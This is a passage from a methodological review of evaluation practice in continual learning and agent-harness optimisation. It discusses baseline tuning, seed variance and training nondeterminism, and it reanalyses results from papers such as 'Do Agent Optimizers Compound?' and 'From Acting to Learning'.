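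A poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline can make a new method look better than it is. *Merge before Forget* (2025) tested a sequential LoRA baseline on Llama-2-7B-chat with three learning rates, of which 0.0001 worked best. At 0.001, the baseline scored 6.0, 0.0 and 19.7 on three task orders, a mean of 8.6, and almost any new method would look good by comparison. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) doesn't study continual learning, but it suggests the problem may extend to the wider literature. It found that nine more elaborate versions of LoRA performed about as well as plain LoRA once each had a suitable learning rate, and that fewer than 30% of 64 earlier studies had tuned the learning rate.

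Gains are also harder to judge when baseline scores are copied. *SuRe* (2025) replays the examples that a model predicts worst, and compares this with LoRA methods whose scores come from another paper. With batches of 64, its basic version averaged 77.2, against a copied 76.1 for OLieRA, one of those methods. With batches of eight, it averaged 76.5, which cuts the lead from 1.1 points to 0.4. A variant with an additional slow learner still led by 1.6 points with the smaller batches. That lead is more convincing, but rerunning OLieRA under the same conditions would be better evidence than either comparison.

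Seeds matter at least as much as they do for images. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, one setting of generated replay scored 30.3, 17.1 and 16.2 with three seeds, a mean of 21.2. Another setting averaged 20.8. Someone who ran the first setting with only its best seed would have reported a gain of more than nine points over the second, although the averages differ by only 0.4. The number of seeds needed depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found variances from 0.07 on one task to 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 points.

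### Testing whether agent improvements last

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, applied task sequences to software that improves agents. The software edits an agent's harness, meaning everything around the language model, such as its instructions, tools and control code. If the software overfits to the first tasks, its edits may be useless or harmful on later ones.

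Wang and colleagues used 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of automatically checked work in a computer terminal. Every agent ran on GPT-5.5. Three optimisers each made 200 attempts at an initial 12 tasks while improving the agent. The researchers then tested the improved agents on those 12 tasks and on ten new ones, before giving each optimiser another 200 attempts on all 22.

GEPA rewrites the instructions, and Meta Harness edits the code. RELAI-VCL can change almost any part of the harness, but rejects a change if the agent then fails at something it could do before. Each agent tried every task twice, which gives these results:

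| Agent | First 12 tasks | All 22, before second round | New ten alone | All 22, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15/24 (62.5%) | 25/44 (56.8%) | 10/20 (50%) | 25/44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17/24 (70.8%) | 24/44 (54.5%) | 7/20 (35%) | 32/44 (72.7%) |
| Meta Harness | 16/24 (66.7%) | 30/44 (68.2%) | 14/20 (70%) | 26/44 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19/24 (79.2%) | 32/44 (72.7%) | 13/20 (65%) | 34/44 (77.3%) |

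The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Subtracting the second column from the third gives the figures for the new tasks alone, assuming the larger test reused the earlier attempts. For RELAI-VCL, the result is exactly the 65% the paper reports.

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both transfers to new tasks and keeps improving. But on the new tasks alone, Meta Harness had 14 successes and RELAI-VCL had 13. RELAI-VCL led across all 22 tasks combined because it had done better on the 12 it had already practised. After the second round, it led GEPA by two successes out of 44.

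GEPA fell below the original agent by one attempt out of 44. On the new tasks alone, the gap was three attempts out of 20, about one standard error if the attempts are independent. GEPA's instructions are better evidence of overfitting, because they grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and the added text was lessons about particular tasks.

This kind of uncertainty is normal with small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. RELAI-VCL's final lead over the original agent, nine successes in 44, is about two standard errors, so it probably did improve the agent. Its lead over GEPA is only half a standard error. The RELAI-VCL paper reports one optimised agent per method at each stage, so these calculations don't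 account for the chance that an optimiser would find different changes on another run.

The design can't show that rejecting regressions caused the improvement, since RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the harness than its competitors. Running RELAI-VCL without the rejection rule would separate the two effects. The final test also uses the tasks from the second search, so it needs a third, unseen set, similar to Cha and Cho's use of separate datasets.

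The paper also lacks a simple baseline that keeps the old agent when the new one is worse. Meta Harness fell from 30 successes to 26 in the second round. Keeping the old version would have raised its average over the three tests from 64.6% to 67.7%, ahead of GEPA's 66.0%. All three authors work for RELAI.ai, the company that makes RELAI-VCL. This is another reason to want an outside rerun, which is possible because they have released the agents.

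### When the same seed gives a different agent

In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training itself varies. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on records of successful actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, to find out which records to train on.

An earlier experiment from the same project repeated four training runs with the same initial weights, selected records and graphics cards. All four repeats produced different final weights. Success on 64 test tasks changed by 0, −4.7, +1.6 and −1.6 percentage points, so the largest change was three tasks. Retesting two stored models gave exactly the original scores, which suggests that the differences arose during training. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, by contrast, rerunning the lucky seed three weeks later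 gave the same score, so how closely a rerun with the same seed reproduces a result depends on the training setup.

The repeats also reversed a ranking. With records from one source, choosing the most predictable actions scored 34.4% against 31.3% for random choice in the first run, but 29.7% against 31.3% in the repeat.

API and Generic are two collections of records. The main experiment compares random choice with two other selection rules. One takes the actions that the untrained model finds least predictable. The other, gradient selection, takes the records whose training updates best match those for 40 example actions. Yan and colleagues tested the models first on 128 development tasks, then on 128 held-out tasks. Each score is a mean over 16 training runs.

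| Selection rule | API, development | API, held back | Generic, development | Generic, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.2 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 60.1 |
| Least predictable | 77.3 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| Gradient | 81.4 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 69.1 |

On the development tasks, gradient selection gained 4.1 to 8.3 points over the other two rules. Repeating one run can shift its score by 4.7 points, so a single pair of runs could easily hide or reverse a gain of 4.1, but averaging makes this much less likely. The four changes between repeated runs imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points per run, so the difference between two means of 16 independent runs would have a standard deviation of 1.8 × √(2/16), or about 0.6 points. This estimate is rough because it uses only four repeats, on different tasks, and the 16 runs are not fully independent because they share eight sets of initial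 weights. Still, gradient selection beat both rules for all eight sets in both collections, so random variation in training is a poor explanation for the gain.

Gradient selection's advantage may come partly from information about the test. It used 40 example actions from placement and cleaning tasks, the same two kinds that the test used, and the other rules didn't use these examples for selection. When Yan and colleagues forced every rule to keep the same mix of tasks and actions, gradient selection and random choice both scored 77.3% on the API records. On the Generic records, gradient selection still led by 3.2 points. At least for API, much of the advantage may come from choosing more suitable kinds of tasks. A fair baseline would use the 40 examples to set the mix, then choose records at random within it.

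A trained model should also be compared with the original model. Here the original solved 67.2% of the development tasks, the same share as after training on random Generic records. The paper's title refers to continually learning agents, but the paper tests only one stage of training, so it can't show whether an agent would keep what it had learned through a second stage.

### The cost of checking these results

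Independent reruns are rarer here than in image classification, where two libraries together include reruns of dozens of results. Most of the comparisons above come from papers that also propose a method. The survey *Beyond Static Models* is a useful exception, but it covers only seven methods on one fairly old model.

Cost is part of the reason, though it varies a lot. Yan and colleagues trained and tested 288 small models in about 104 GPU hours, which a university group could repeat. Studies of agents that run on commercial models are harder to repeat. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75%, a study needs about 325 independent attempts per agent, or 15 per task with 22 tasks, while Wang and colleagues made two per task. More attempts would still not show how much the optimisers' results vary between runs. Measuring that requires rerunning the optimisers, and each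 repeat of all three over both rounds takes another 1,200 attempts.

A provider can also update or withdraw a model between the original study and the rerun. If an agent scored 77% in July and 70% in December, the cause could be the agent, the model or chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact model version and saving every attempt. They should also rerun the original agent alongside the improved one, alternating between them so that any change in the service affects both. If the original agent also dropped by seven points, the improvement may still hold. For claims about the training method, a model with downloadable weights is safer because another team can run the same version years later.
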